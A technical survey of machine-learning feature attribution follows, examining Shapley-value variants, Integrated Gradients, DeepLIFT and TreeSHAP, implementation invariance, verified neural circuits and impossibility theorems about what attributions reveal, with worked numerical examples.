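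Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a two-feature example with $v(\varnothing) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 1$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 3$. The features are interchangeable, so their Shapley values are both 1.5. Adding feature 2 first and crediting each feature with the resulting increase in $v$ instead gives 2 to feature 1 and 1 to feature 2. Van Batenburg traces the mistake in the original proof to a step that swaps two features, which is valid only if symmetry holds, and proves a corrected theorem that includes symmetry.

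The mistake also affects the explanation of what is wrong with the Saabas method. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) argues that the method must violate consistency because it doesn't average over all orders. But a single fixed order would have been consistent. With fever always first, the credit for cough rises from 40 to 45, and with cough always first it rises from 20 to 25. The Saabas method fails because it takes its order from the tree, and the order changed between model A and model B. (One version of TreeSHAP, the fast SHAP algorithm for trees, can also depend on a tree's layout.)

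### Uniqueness for a given value function

Neither theorem helps anyone choose a value function. The four attributions computed earlier for $x_1 + 2x_1x_2$, which ranged from $(2,1)$ to $(0.75, 0.75)$, all come from applying the same rule to different value functions, and that rule meets every condition in both theorems. Once someone has chosen a value function, the uniqueness theorem still rules out every other way of dividing the credit, so Sundararajan and Najmi go too far when they conclude that the variety of attributions makes the result "meaningless". But the theorem can't justify a claim that one version of SHAP is the only fair one.

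Sundararajan and Najmi therefore state conditions on the model $f$ itself. They show that, given some technical requirements, baseline SHAP is the only method that is efficient, linear and symmetric, gives zero credit to unused features, and meets two further conditions. The first is that changing a feature's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not affect the credit. The second, *demand monotonicity*, is that if the output never falls as a feature increases, raising that feature in the input must not lower its credit. Unlike consistency, which compares two models, this condition compares two inputs to the same model.

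A matching theorem for Integrated Gradients replaces demand monotonicity with *proportionality*. When the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, proportionality requires each feature's credit to be proportional to its value. Choosing between the two methods therefore means choosing between these two conditions, and users of either method still have to pick a baseline.

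A condition on $f$ can fail even when the matching condition on $v$ holds. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example $f = x_1 + x_2$, with independent features that each equal 1 or 2. If $x_1$ is 2 with probability $p$ and $x_2$ is 2 with probability $q$, interventional SHAP at $(2,2)$ gives $x_1$ a credit of $1-p$ and $x_2$ a credit of $1-q$. They regard this as a failure of symmetry because $f$ treats the two features alike. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that a value further from its average should get more credit when the attribution explains a departure from the average output. Their reply is convincing for that purpose, and it shows that a seemingly obvious condition may not suit every use of attribution.

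### Missing, null and unused features

Missingness is much weaker than the null-feature property, though the two sound similar. Lundberg and Lee require only that a feature missing from the input being explained gets zero credit. Van Batenburg gives the example of a failed measurement. If the input has all its features, missingness has no effect.

A null feature is one whose presence never changes the value function. An *unused* feature never changes the model's output, whatever the other features are. Shapley values are always zero for null features, but whether an unused feature is null depends on the value function. An unused feature is null under baseline and interventional SHAP, because replacing its value leaves every output the same. It may not be null under conditional SHAP, because knowing its value can change what one expects of the other features.

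A feature can also be null even though the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this when explaining a loan denial. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets no credit even if the model relies heavily on it, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. According to *Null importance* (2026), the meaning of zero importance "depends entirely on the choice of value functional", the paper's term for the value function.

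### A copied feature

Janzing and colleagues give a minimal example of an unused feature that gets credit. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. Each feature is 0 or 1 with probability $\tfrac12$, and the input is $(1,1)$.

| Value function | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
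| Interventional | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Under conditional SHAP, conditioning on $x_2 = 1$ makes $x_1 = 1$ certain, so feature 2 raises the expected output by $\tfrac12$ if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second, for an average of $\tfrac14$. Under interventional SHAP, fixing $x_2$ doesn't change the distribution of $x_1$, so feature 2 adds nothing in either order.

An imperfect copy also gets credit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a version in which $x_2$ matches $x_1$ with probability $p$. Conditional SHAP gives feature 2 a credit of $\tfrac12(p - \tfrac12)$ at the input $(1,1)$. This is 0.2 when the features match 90% of the time, and zero only when they are independent.

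The result is consistent with Shapley's theorem because the null-feature condition applies to $v$, and feature 2 changes the conditional $v$. Janzing and colleagues accept this but reply that people who explain a model care about $f$.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend interventional SHAP with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers a program receives. Income and education may influence each other in the world, but a program can receive a different income while its other inputs stay the same. If someone sets the inputs in $S$ and leaves the rest to vary as usual, the expected output is exactly the interventional $v(S)$. Calculating it doesn't require a theory of how the real attributes cause one another. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used independent draws only as an approximation,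 but Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right definition.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), including Lundberg and Lee, say that interventional SHAP is true to the model, that conditional SHAP is true to the data, and that the choice between them should depend on the application.

They support interventional SHAP with an experiment on a loan model trained on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then replaced as many as ten of them with their average values, one at a time. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted log odds of default far more than following the conditional ranking. But the design of the test favors this result. In a linear model, a feature's interventional Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average,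 which is exactly the change that the test measures. The experiment therefore illustrates what interventional SHAP calculates but adds little independent evidence that applicants should prefer it.

Their case for conditional SHAP comes from cancer biology. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 genes near the top, because it also gave credit to dropped genes that were correlated with those the model kept. This helps a biologist choose which genes to test next. Changing the model can have a similar effect. Elastic Net tends to keep correlated features together and spread weight among them, so interventional SHAP spreads credit among them too.

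The two sides draw opposite conclusions about fairness from the fact that conditional SHAP can credit unused features. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, and conditional SHAP still gave it credit because it is correlated with features the model did use. They suggest that such credit could help detect a model that relies on stand-ins for an excluded sensitive feature. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses the excluded feature. Both can happen, because the credit doesn't show whether the model uses a feature or the feature is only correlated with others it uses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this as a debate about "indirect influence" and finds serious problems with each value function.

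The problem with interventional SHAP is that it evaluates the model at unrealistic inputs. In the copied-feature example, these are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which never occur. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $2x_1 - x_2$ give the same output for every record in that data, and conditional SHAP gives all three the attribution $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$. Interventional SHAP gives them $(\tfrac12, 0)$, $(0, \tfrac12)$ and $(1, -\tfrac12)$, which differ only because the models differ on inputs that the data doesn't contain.

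These differences matter if the features might stop varying together after deployment, because the three models would then behave differently. Otherwise, the differences describe behavior that will never affect anyone and that training may have left arbitrary. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) takes the second view and concludes from its experiments that explanations should use only realistic inputs.

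Conditional SHAP avoids unrealistic inputs but needs an estimate of how the features depend on one another, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that errors in this estimate carry over to the attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi describe an extreme case. Suppose a program estimates $v(S)$ by averaging over the records that exactly match the input on $S$, and each of the input's feature values is unique in the data. Fixing any one feature then leaves only the input itself, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, and every feature gets the same score overall.

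They tested this on a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. Conditional SHAP gave credit to the other seven, and adding a tiny bit of random noise to the data would have made all ten scores identical. Counting approximate matches reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be. This is a strong objection to estimating conditional SHAP by exact matching, though not to the conditional value function itself.

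Some researchers try to avoid the choice. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the credit into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between features. In the copied-feature example, subtracting the interventional attribution from the conditional one leaves $(-\tfrac14, +\tfrac14)$, the credit that correlation moves from feature 1 to its copy.

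*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) instead multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input, so unrealistic inputs have little influence. A feature is then guaranteed zero credit only if neither the model nor the density depends on it. However, the attributions add up to a change in that product, which is harder to interpret than a change in the model's output.

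Interventional SHAP suits questions about what the program does with its inputs, and conditional SHAP suits questions about how informative the features are about its output. When features are strongly correlated, reporting both is the better compromise because it answers the two questions separately. If only one is practical, the choice depends on which question is being asked.

### What the model's internals can settle

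An analyst who can read the model can often prove that a feature is unused, which black-box queries can't do for a continuous feature. In a tree ensemble, a feature is unused if no tree tests it, and its baseline and interventional SHAP values are then exactly zero for every input. Queries can prove that a model does use a feature by finding two inputs that differ only in that feature and produce different outputs.

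A connection in the network doesn't prove that the feature matters. A network could compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2) - x_2,$$

which has non-zero weights on $x_2$ but equals zero for every value of it. Showing that the terms cancel takes algebra or a verifier, and inspecting the weights one by one isn't enough.

The internals don't determine which value function to use. The formula $f = x_1$ fully describes how the model computes its output, yet both $(\tfrac12, 0)$ and $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ are correct Shapley values for the input $(1,1)$. Calculating the second also requires knowing that $x_2$ copies $x_1$, a fact about the data that isn't in the formula.

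## Whether attributions may depend on how a function is implemented

The conditions in the previous section compare models by their outputs. A method that reads the internals can also use facts that the outputs don't reveal, such as the order in which a decision tree tests its features. A method has *implementation invariance* if such facts never change its answer. Let $f_M$ be the function that a model $M$ computes. For any two models $M$ and $M'$, with the same baseline or background data, the condition is

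$$f_M(x) = f_{M'}(x) \ \text{for every } x \quad \Longrightarrow \quad A(M, x) = A(M', x) \ \text{for every } x$$

where $A(M, x)$ is the attribution for the input $x$.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed an axiom that attributions should be the same for any two networks that compute the same function. A network often has more weights than it needs, so different settings of the weights can produce the same function, and training may end at any of them depending on its random starting point. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. They consider it undesirable for attributions to change because of such differences.

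Implementation invariance is compatible with white-box access because it restricts a method's answer, not how the method computes it. A method may read the weights, provided its answer depends on them only through the function they compute. For example, a network can compute $x_1 + 2x_1x_2$ by adding the two terms or by multiplying $x_1$ by $1 + 2x_2$. Backpropagation takes different steps in each case but finds the same derivatives. Integrated Gradients averages such derivatives, so it is implementation invariant. Baseline, interventional and conditional SHAP are also implementation invariant, because their coalition values come entirely from the model's outputs.

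An attribution method whose mathematical definition satisfies implementation invariance can still violate it when computed in software. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ outputs $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But software has to assign ReLU a slope at zero, usually 0, and with that choice it computes a slope of 0 for this network at $x = 0$.

### Two trees that compute the same function

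TreeSHAP has an interventional version, which uses background data, and a path-dependent version, which uses the number of training records that went down each branch, as stored in the tree. When the path-dependent version reaches a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by those counts.

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, show that this version is not implementation invariant. Their example has two features between −1 and 1, and only the signs matter:

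| Region | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Share of data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$, left part | negative | negative | 0.33 | 2.03 |
| $R_1$, right part | positive | negative | 0.01 | 2.03 |
| $R_2$ | negative | positive | 0.27 | 1 |
| $R_3$ | positive | positive | 0.39 | 2 |

Tree 1 tests $x_2$ first. If $x_2$ is negative, the tree outputs 2.03; otherwise, it tests $x_1$. Tree 2 tests $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ in both branches. The two trees give the same output for every input.

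For an input in $R_2$, the output is 1. The average output is $0.34 \times 2.03 + 0.27 \times 1 + 0.39 \times 2 = 1.7402$, so the attributions must sum to $1 - 1.7402 = -0.7402$. The remaining step is to find the value of each feature on its own.

In tree 1, if only $x_1$ is known, the first split is on a missing feature. The algorithm gives weight 0.34 to the output 2.03 and weight 0.66 to the other branch, where the negative $x_1$ leads to 1:

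$$v(\{1\}) = 0.34 \times 2.03 + 0.66 \times 1 = 1.3502.$$

If only $x_2$ is known, the algorithm goes straight to the branch for positive $x_2$ and averages over $x_1$ there:

$$v(\{2\}) = \frac{0.27 \times 1 + 0.39 \times 2}{0.66} = 1.5909.$$

Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[(1.3502 - 1.7402) + (1 - 1.5909)\bigr] = -0.490,$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[(1.5909 - 1.7402) + (1 - 1.3502)\bigr] = -0.250.$$

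In tree 2, knowing only $x_1$ leads to the left branch, whose value is $(0.33 \times 2.03 + 0.27 \times 1)/0.60 = 1.5665$. Knowing only $x_2$ gives $0.60 \times 1 + 0.40 \times 2 = 1.4$. The same averaging produces the second row below.

| Method | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree 1 | 1.350 | 1.591 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree 2 | 1.567 | 1.400 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
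| Interventional, either tree | 1.350 | 1.400 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional, either tree | 1.567 | 1.591 | −0.382 | −0.358 |

(The conditional row assumes that the data are spread evenly within each region.)

Each tree takes one coalition value from the interventional row and the other from the conditional row. If the missing feature is at the root, the branch weights are shares of the whole dataset, as in interventional SHAP. If it is further down, the split on the known feature has already narrowed the records, so the weights are conditional. The tree's layout therefore determines which value function applies to which coalition. More training data wouldn't help, because the calculation above already uses the exact shares. The problem disappears if the features are independent.

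Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that training could plausibly produce either tree. Training algorithms commonly try to minimize the variance left after a split, and the first split leaves 0.160 in tree 1 and 0.158 in tree 2. For the 27% of records in $R_2$, the choice between these nearly equal splits determines which feature receives most of the attribution for the low output.

The example shows that attributions can depend on how a function is implemented, but not how often they do. In *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021) compared both versions of TreeSHAP with a third method on medical data. The two versions differed much less from each other than from the third method. Of the two, though, only the interventional version guarantees that attributions don't depend on the implementation.

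### Credit passed back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the nodes of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this until it reaches the input features. DeepLIFT works similarly but uses changes from a baseline. If a node's input rose by 2 and its output by 1, DeepLIFT's basic rule multiplies the credit passed back through that node by $\tfrac12$. Using large changes instead of slopes avoids giving a feature zero credit just because the function is flat at the input.

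Sundararajan and colleagues show with two small networks that both methods break the axiom:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when $x_1 < 1$. Neither is positive there, so both networks output 0, and the two functions are equal everywhere.

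At the input $(3,1)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$, the output rises from 0 to 1. In the first network, the expression inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, twice as much as the output, so DeepLIFT halves the features' contributions of 3 and −1 and returns $(1.5, -0.5)$. In the second network, the term $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ contributes 2 and the other term contributes −1. The outer ReLU leaves these contributions unchanged, so DeepLIFT returns $(2, -1)$.

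The difference comes from where each network subtracts the constant 1. The first subtracts it where it combines the features, which reduces the credit given to both. The second subtracts it from $x_1$ alone, so only feature 1 loses credit. Integrated Gradients and baseline SHAP both give $(1.5, -0.5)$ for either network.

Layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same two results as DeepLIFT if it assigns all the credit to the features. If it assigns some to the constants, it gives $(3, -1)$ for both networks, the same as gradient times input. The result then no longer depends on the network, but it sums to 2 although the output rose by only 1.

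Sundararajan and colleagues say the failure occurs because the chain rule doesn't hold for finite changes. But their formula describes a single chain of operations, where the intermediate change cancels and the rule does hold. The failure arises when a node combines several inputs, because the method must then divide one finite change among them, and the division depends on where in the network the inputs are combined.

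### The claim that only Integrated Gradients qualifies

Sundararajan and colleagues went on to argue that a list of axioms singles out Integrated Gradients. Their argument uses *path methods*, which add up the gradient along some path from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients is the path method that uses a straight line. The argument has two steps:

1. Only path methods are implementation invariant, efficient and linear and give zero credit to unused features.
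2. Among path methods, only Integrated Gradients *preserves symmetry*. This means that if swapping two features never changes the output, and the features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal credit.

Lerma and Lucas (2021) illustrate the second step in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* with the function $x_1x_2$ and paths from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Feature 1's credit is the area under the path, and feature 2's is the area above it. The straight line gives each feature $\tfrac12$. The curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ gives them $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$ respectively, which breaks symmetry.

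Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that averages over several paths, including Shapley values, satisfy the same axioms. Both steps also had gaps that they didn't notice.

Lundstrom and colleagues found the gap in the first step. It relied on a theorem from economics about dividing a shared cost, where the cost never falls as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks don't obey these restrictions, and without them the axioms allow paths that double back. Take $x_1x_2$ with the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,0)$, and follow the path

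$$(0,0) \to (0,1) \to (1,1) \to (1,0).$$

The output stays at 0 on the first leg, rises to 1 as $x_1$ increases and falls back to 0 as $x_2$ decreases. The attribution is $(1, -1)$. It sums to 0, which matches the total change in output, and comes from a method that satisfies all four axioms, but feature 2 gets −1 although its value is the same in the baseline and the input.

Lundstrom and colleagues' repair adds a condition called *non-decreasing positivity*, which says that no feature may get negative credit if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values toward their input values. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy both this condition and the original axioms are exactly those that average attributions along paths that never double back. The result extends to ReLU networks wherever the attributions exist. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the original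 axioms also allow methods that don't average attributions along paths.

Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the second step. Symmetry doesn't constrain two features whose values differ, so a path method can use a straight line when the values match and a curve otherwise. For the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,2)$, their formula gives the path $(t^2,\, t^2 + t)$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. For the function $x_1x_2$, this path produces the attribution $(\tfrac76, \tfrac56)$, where Integrated Gradients gives $(1,1)$. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to use it in practice, but it still disproves the theorem.

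The original proof that Integrated Gradients is efficient, meaning that its attributions sum to the change in output between the baseline and the input, assumed only that the function is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase function meets both conditions and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. The corrected proof also requires a limit on how fast the output can change, which ReLU networks satisfy.

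Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the second step by requiring that credit not depend on a feature's units or zero point. If the input and baseline differ in every feature, changing the units and zero points can turn the input into $(1, \dots, 1)$ and the baseline into $(0, \dots, 0)$. Every feature then has the same input value and the same baseline value, so the path must be straight by symmetry, and it stays straight when the change is reversed. Therefore, among path methods whose paths never double back, only Integrated Gradients preserves symmetry and gives credit that doesn't depend on units or zero points.

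They also proved uniqueness results that aren't limited to path methods. One adds non-decreasing positivity to Sundararajan and Najmi's theorem based on proportionality, which closes the same gap that the first step had. Another resembles Young's theorem for Shapley values, but compares slopes instead of marginal contributions. If one function's slope in feature $i$ never exceeds another function's slope in feature $j$ between the baseline and the input, then feature $i$'s credit per unit of change in the first function must not exceed feature $j$'s in the second. For smooth functions, Integrated Gradients is the only method that meets this condition, is efficient and linear, and gives unused features zero credit.

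These theorems are useful for choosing among methods that depend only on the function, but they can't show that a method *should* depend only on the function, because they assume that it does.

### Explanations that follow the decision path

Campbell and colleagues reject that assumption for decision trees. They want to explain how a particular tree reached a particular prediction, so they propose that a feature get zero credit if the tree didn't test it for the input in question. They call this the *local dummy player* property.

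The Eject method makes the value function depend on the tree's structure. It assigns each internal node a value in the same way as the leaves, typically the average for the training records that reached it. It then follows the input's path down the tree. If the next split tests a missing feature, it stops and returns the current node's value.

The trees from Filom and colleagues' example show the effect. When both features are negative, both trees output 2.03, but tree 1 tests only $x_2$ before reaching a leaf, while tree 2 tests both features.

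| Method | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, either tree | −0.195 | 0.485 |
| Eject, tree 1 | 0 | 0.290 |
| Eject, tree 2 | 0.058 | 0.232 |

Interventional SHAP gives feature 1 negative credit because a negative $x_1$ lowers the function's output whenever $x_2$ is positive, but tree 1 does not use $x_1$ for this input. Eject gives feature 1 zero credit in tree 1 and a small positive credit in tree 2, so it breaks implementation invariance. Filom and colleagues also prove this violation with two trees that make the same splits in a different order. Eject ranks the features in opposite orders in these two trees for a quarter of all inputs.

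Credit for untested features can be substantial. Campbell and colleagues trained a forest of 10,000 trees to predict breast cancer patients' disease-free survival from 12,770 gene-expression features. The credit TreeSHAP gave to features that played no part in a patient's prediction could be as large as the average credit for that patient. Those features might have mattered if others had been different, so this credit isn't an error in TreeSHAP.

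Eject suits an auditor who wants to know which features the program checked in one case, although the auditor can learn much of this by reading the path. Using it to advise the person affected is riskier, because a feature with zero credit can determine the outcome once another feature changes.

### Circuits with proven guarantees

Researchers who study the mechanisms of neural networks often look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces some behavior on its own. To test a candidate, they keep its components running and fix the values of all the others, a technique called *patching*. A circuit is a set of internal components rather than a list of numbers for the input features, and it depends on the implementation by design.

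Tests on sampled inputs can't show that a circuit also works between the samples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to prove that it does throughout a region. Let $f_C(z)$ be the circuit's output for the input $z$, with every other component fixed at a chosen value. The first guarantee is

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region.}$$

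The proof joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then uses the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. A second guarantee covers the choice of patching values. For selected inputs, the circuit's output must stay within $\delta$ of the network's when the components outside the circuit are set to any values that inputs from the region can produce.

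They tested the first guarantee on small image models from four datasets. Of the circuits found by sampling, between 9.5% and 46.5% stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, depending on the dataset. All the circuits found by the verified search did, but they were slightly larger. For handwritten digits, for example, they averaged 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6. The verified search took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit on average, compared with less than half a second for sampling. Current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

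This guarantee means that one part of a particular network is enough to reproduce the network's output near chosen inputs. An attribution method satisfies implementation invariance if it gives identical attributions to models with identical outputs. Neither property implies the other, and neither identifies a single true mechanism.

Hadad and colleagues give a toy network that shows why a proven circuit need not be the only one. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six components. The output is 1 if an odd number of the components equal 1, an operation written $\oplus$:

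$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$, so the network outputs $x_2$. The circuit $\{v_1\}$ reproduces this output for every input. So does $\{v_2, v_4\}$, though neither $v_2$ nor $v_4$ is enough alone. A search that removes one component at a time can stop at $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$, where removing any one component changes the output but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together doesn't. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if a circuit must meet both guarantees, the patching region contains the input region, and every mixture of possible internal values is itself possible. The last condition is hard to meet because components that respond to the same input usually vary together.

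Baseline SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give $x_1$ zero credit in this network, which is correct because the output never depends on it. But four of the six components read $x_1$. If an engineer deleted $v_2$ to make the network smaller, the output would become $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which does depend on $x_1$. An implementation-invariant attribution can't reveal this, because it would be the same for a network that computed the same function without reading $x_1$.

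## What an attribution lets a reader infer about the model

Readers can't learn how a model computes its function from an implementation-invariant attribution, but they often expect to learn something about the function itself. A rejected loan applicant may take a positive score for income to mean that a higher income would have helped, and an engineer may take a near-zero score for a watermark in an image to mean that the classifier ignores it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither conclusion follows for a wide range of methods and models.

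The applicant's problem is called *recourse*, and the engineer's is called *spurious features*. Both concern whether the model's output rises, falls or stays the same as feature $j$ moves within some distance $\delta$ of its value in the input $x$.

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem has four premises:

- The method is efficient, and its reference output is the average over a reference distribution (which can be a single baseline).
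- The method is linear in a particular sense. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then feature $j$ gets the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model.
- The reference distribution puts some weight outside the neighborhood of $x$.
- The class of possible models is rich enough that, whatever a model does near $x$, some other model in the class does the same there and continues in straight pieces of any slope further away. ReLU networks meet this condition.

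The conclusion is about tests that see only the attribution. Such a test has a null hypothesis, for example that the output rises with feature $j$ near $x$, and it rejects the hypothesis with a probability that depends on the scores. Its *specificity* is the probability that it doesn't reject a true hypothesis, and its *sensitivity* is the probability that it rejects a false one, each taken for the model on which the test does worst. The theorem says that

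$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A test that rejects at random with probability $p$, without using the attribution, has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1-p$. No test based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than such a random test.

One feature is enough to show why. Take the input 1, the baseline 0 and the neighborhood from 0.5 to 1.5, and compare the models

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 2 - x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x).$$

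Both $f$ and $g$ output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. With a single feature, efficiency determines the whole attribution, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients give both models a score of 1. But $f$ rises throughout the neighborhood, while $g$ falls. The ReLU term in $g$ is zero above 0.5, so it affects $g$ only outside the neighborhood. Replacing its coefficient 4 with $k$ changes the score to $k/2 - 1$, which can be any number, while the slope near the input stays at −1.

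Since the scores of $f$ and $g$ are equal, a test must reject the hypothesis "the output rises" with the same probability $p$ for both. The hypothesis is true for $f$ and false for $g$, so the test's specificity is at most $1-p$ and its sensitivity is at most $p$, which add up to at most 1. With more features, the linearity premise lets us apply the same construction to one feature's own function $f_j$ without changing the other scores.

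The score of 1 for $g$ correctly reflects that the input produces a higher output than the baseline. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls to 1 at the input. A model that predicts a patient's recovery from the dose of a drug could behave this way. The score would be positive because the patient's dose is better than none, even if it is already past the best dose and more would do harm.

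### How far the premises reach

Baseline SHAP, interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients all satisfy the premises about the method. Conditional SHAP doesn't when features depend on each other, because it then isn't linear in the required sense. In the earlier example where $x_2$ copies $x_1$, it gives the copy half the credit for the model $x_1$. But for any model $f_1(x_1)$ with such a copy, each feature gets $\frac{1}{2}\left(f_1(x_1) - \mathbb{E}[f_1(x_1)]\right)$, and changing $f_1$ far from the input can still move this attribution to any value.

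*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) argues that Shapley values fail to distinguish so many value functions because of linearity, in the broader form used in Shapley's theorem. With ten features and $v(\varnothing)$ fixed at zero, a value function consists of 1,023 free numbers but has only ten Shapley values, so it can change in 1,013 independent ways without changing any score. But dropping linearity can't remove the problem entirely, because any continuous rule that maps 1,023 numbers to ten must give some different functions the same scores.

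The premise about the reference distribution is easier to avoid. If the baseline in the example is 0.9 instead of 0, it lies inside the neighborhood, and the scores become 0.1 for $f$ and −0.1 for $g$. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) proposes a similar version of SHAP that draws replacement values from near the input and still satisfies the Shapley axioms. The theorem still applies if any of the reference distribution's weight lies outside the neighborhood, but a small weight may be harmless in practice. If the output is a probability and 2% of the reference distribution lies outside, the model's behavior there can shift a one-feature score by at most 0.02. However, a local score no longer explains why this applicant's result differs from the average applicant's, which is often what people want to know.

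The richness premise fails for linear models. In these models, a feature's score is its weight times its distance from the baseline, so dividing the score by that distance gives the slope exactly. The premise also fails if the output is known never to reverse direction as the feature increases. The feature's marginal contributions then all have the same sign or are zero, so a positive score for a feature above its baseline proves that the output never falls as that feature rises. A developer can build a network with this property by restricting the signs of its weights.

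Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask more generally how simple a model has to be for an explanation to rule anything out. They start from a class of functions that represents what the reader already knows, for example that the model is a decision tree. Learning the prediction at $x$ narrows the class, and learning the explanation may narrow it further. The explanation is *informative* if, with positive probability, this further narrowing reduces the number of combinations of outputs the class can produce on a random finite sample of other inputs.

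Interventional SHAP is informative for trees of bounded depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. The scores at $x$ depend only on the average output and on the outputs for points that share at least one coordinate with $x$. A deep enough tree can isolate each sampled point in a leaf too small to contain any such point. The outputs on these leaves can then change without affecting the scores, provided that outputs elsewhere change to compensate. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so it cannot isolate every sampled point once the sample is large enough.

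The negative result holds even for sums of one-feature functions, where SHAP recovers each function's contribution perfectly. If those functions can be arbitrarily deep trees, knowing a function's contribution at one point doesn't constrain its contribution at the next point at all. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations doesn't help.

This standard counts only what a reader can exclude with certainty, although someone who thinks wildly irregular models are unlikely could reasonably learn something from the scores. It also counts an explanation as informative if it restricts the model in even a tiny region, so the positive results don't guarantee that a doctor or loan applicant will learn anything useful. Günther and colleagues recommend telling recipients how complex the model is along with the scores. White-box access makes that possible, since anyone who can inspect a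 tree can measure its depth. Someone who reads the whole tree already knows the function, so the attribution only summarizes what they know.

### How often the inference fails

A worst-case theorem can show that attributions are wrong about some models, but they may still usually be right about the models people train. The theorem doesn't give an error rate, because that depends on how common each kind of model is.

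For a quadratic $ax + bx^2$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the slope at the input 1 is $a + 2b$. A score has the wrong sign if its sign differs from the slope's.

| Reference values | Score | Share of models with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a + b$ | 10% |
| −1 and 1, equally often | $a$ | 35% |
| −2 and 2, equally often | $a - 3b$ | 75% |

In the last row, a reader who took every positive score to mean that the output falls would be right three times out of four. So attributions can be informative on average, but how to read them depends on the reference distribution and the kind of model, and the scores include neither.

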